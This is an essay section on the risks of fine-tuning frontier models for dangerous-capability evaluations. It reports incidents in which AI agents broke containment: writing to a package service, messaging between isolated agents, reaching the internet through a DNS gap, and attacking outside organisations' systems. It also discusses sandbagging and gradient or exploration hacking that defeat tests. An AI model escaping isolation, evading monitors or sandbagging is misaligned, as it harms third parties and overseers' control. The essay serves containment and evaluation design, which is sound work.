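An agent with tools can cause harm without anyone stealing or publishing it. Claude models were able to attack real systems during cyber exercises because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Two of the first three organisations affected did not know about the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

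OpenAI's models have broken through controls meant to keep them offline. The fullest press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese). During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an internal research model got into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. It wrote files to a service that OpenAI used to fetch software packages. Agents that should have been separate exchanged messages through this service, and the model used it to reach the internet.

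OpenAI tightened its controls, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were not enough. On September 20, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

On November 18, OpenAI explained its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company trains models to behave as intended, isolates them, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what they do. It does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, one layer of isolation restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks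 internet access.

A fine-tuning test deliberately weakens the first of the four protections, and evaluators often switch off the blocking safeguards to see what the model can do. Safety then depends on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's reasons for controlling research more strictly than public use also apply here. Models in research may not have finished their safety training, they may work in much larger groups (OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem), and they take many actions that no person reviews individually.

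The ban on live internet access would change OpenAI's gpt-oss test, in which Wallace and colleagues gave the model a web browser. They blocked sites that contained solutions to the hacking challenges, but a blocklist stops only the routes that somebody has thought of. An offline test would need a stored collection of web pages instead, and the evaluators would have to show that the collection was good enough. Browsing accounted for part of the gain in biology, so a poor collection could lower the score and make the model look less dangerous than it is.

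OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. If the system fails, model output stops.

A fast way to halt a model helps only once someone decides to use it. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A 35-second stop would have barely shortened that delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Evaluators can likewise decide before a fine-tuning test which events will end it without further discussion.

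Monitoring on this scale is expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. An outside group may be unable to afford or build such a system, which is another reason for a developer to run the training on the group's behalf.

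Even strong containment needs testing. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the environment's boundaries. The results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Evaluators should build containment for the abilities that the training might produce, since a sandbox that holds the original model may not hold one trained to hack. A model that only answers written questions and has no tools needs much less containment.

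The tuned model should also stay in isolation until the evaluators delete it. OpenAI normally lets staff use a new model after a safety review, and the model then has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. There is no reason to do this with a model that evaluators have made dangerous.

Training for a dangerous task may also make a model misaligned more broadly, as the experiments with insecure code showed. Evaluators can test for this before they give the tuned model tools, and again as training continues. They should not let the tuned model grade other models or write training data for them, because misalignment can pass to another model through data that looks harmless.

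### Testing before alignment is known

A reader of Hubinger's essay on trusting evaluations objected that fine-tuning a sufficiently powerful model for a capability test may be unsafe before anyone can evaluate its alignment. Nobody knows when models will become that powerful, so evaluators could pass the point without noticing. Hubinger replied that the tests are safe if there is strong reason to rule out gradient hacking in the case of SFT, or exploration hacking in the case of RL.

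This reply is incomplete. Ruling out both kinds of hacking makes the score trustworthy, but a model that doesn't resist the training could still learn a dangerous skill and use it outside the test. The objection also creates a problem for Hubinger's rule for training larger models, which puts capability tests before alignment tests. If the capability tests are dangerous, developers need some evidence of alignment before running them.

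OpenAI has accepted a similar point about ordinary training. In August 2026, it said its largest planned RL run would remain on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations provided more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The case for such precautions is stronger when the training is meant to make a model dangerous.

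The objection is stronger for some tests than for others. SFT uses fixed examples, so the model never has tools if evaluators then ask it only written questions. RL on hacking tasks gives the model tools from the start. Evaluators who know little about a model's alignment can therefore begin with SFT and written questions, though these may miss abilities that only appear in long tasks.

Evaluators could fine-tune smaller models from the same family and use the results to predict how dangerous the largest would become. Suppose models with 8, 32 and 128 billion weights score 10, 18 and 30 after fine-tuning, and the danger threshold is 45. The two increases are 8 and 12 points. If the next model, with 512 billion weights, gains another 12, it will score 42, but if the increases keep growing by half, it will score 48. The smaller models' scores are therefore not enough to predict whether it will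 cross the threshold. Smaller models are more useful for finding faults in the containment and for deciding whether to risk the next size up. Misalignment can also be rare in small models and common in large ones, so good behaviour at one size is weak evidence about the next.

**Partial tasks.** Evaluators could train separate copies on separate steps of a dangerous task, so that no copy learns all of it. Suppose a task has five steps and each copy succeeds at its own step 80% of the time. If the successes are independent, the chance of completing all five is

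$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

If the same conditions make every step succeed or fail together, the chance of completing the whole task could be as high as 80%. A cautious evaluator would have to use the higher figure, and might therefore judge a model dangerous when it could not do the whole task. A single model trained on every step might also do better than the separate copies, so even 80% could be too low. A thief who stole all the copies might be able to merge them.

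Evaluators could test the model at regular intervals and stop training early, once it reaches the threshold. If the threshold determines the decision, they don't need to know how far above it the model could go. If the threshold is 60 and the score has never risen by more than 4 points between tests, the final score should be 64 or below. However, RL can bring sudden gains, so the tests need to be frequent. This method also fails if the model sandbags, because the evaluators would see a low score and carry on training.

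These precautions work better together. A developer could start with small models and partial tasks, train the full-sized model only if the earlier results don't settle the decision, and stop training as soon as it crosses the threshold. None of these precautions makes it safe to give tools to a model that may already be able to escape.

### When a test is not worth its risk

A test is useful only if its result could change what the developer does. Let $p$ be the chance that the result leads to a better decision and $B$ the harm which that decision would prevent. Let $q$ be the chance that the test causes a leak or an escape, and $H$ the extra harm that would follow. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the test is worth its risk if

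$$pB > qH.$$

In the first of two invented cases, with harm in arbitrary units, a developer is about to publish a model's weights. The test has a 20% chance of preventing 1,000 units of harm, so its expected benefit is 200 units. The chance of a leak is 0.5%, and a leak would cause only 200 units of extra harm, because attackers could soon tune the published model themselves. The expected harm from a leak is 1 unit, so the developer should run the test.

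In the second case, the developer plans to keep the weights private and has already adopted strict safeguards. The test has only a 2% chance of preventing the same 1,000 units of harm, an expected benefit of 20. The chance of a leak is still 0.5%, but a leak would now cause 10,000 units of harm, because nobody outside could otherwise obtain such a model. The expected harm is 50, so the test is not worth running. Nobody has measured the chance of a leak or an escape well enough for this calculation to be precise. If the answer changes when the evaluators double or halve their guess, they need better containment or a less dangerous test.

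OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever the company plans to do with it. GPT-6 Astra is already rated Critical in cybersecurity, so training it to be an even better hacker would add to the danger without changing that requirement. Testing whether a particular safeguard could contain such a model might still be useful.

A developer can also skip the test, assume that the model is dangerous and protect it accordingly. This may mean restricting a harmless model, which is a loss, especially for researchers and small companies that would have used the weights. Since the team running an evaluation may be reluctant to abandon it, somebody else should decide whether it goes ahead. A developer that cannot contain the tuned model should not run the test or publish the weights as though the model had passed.
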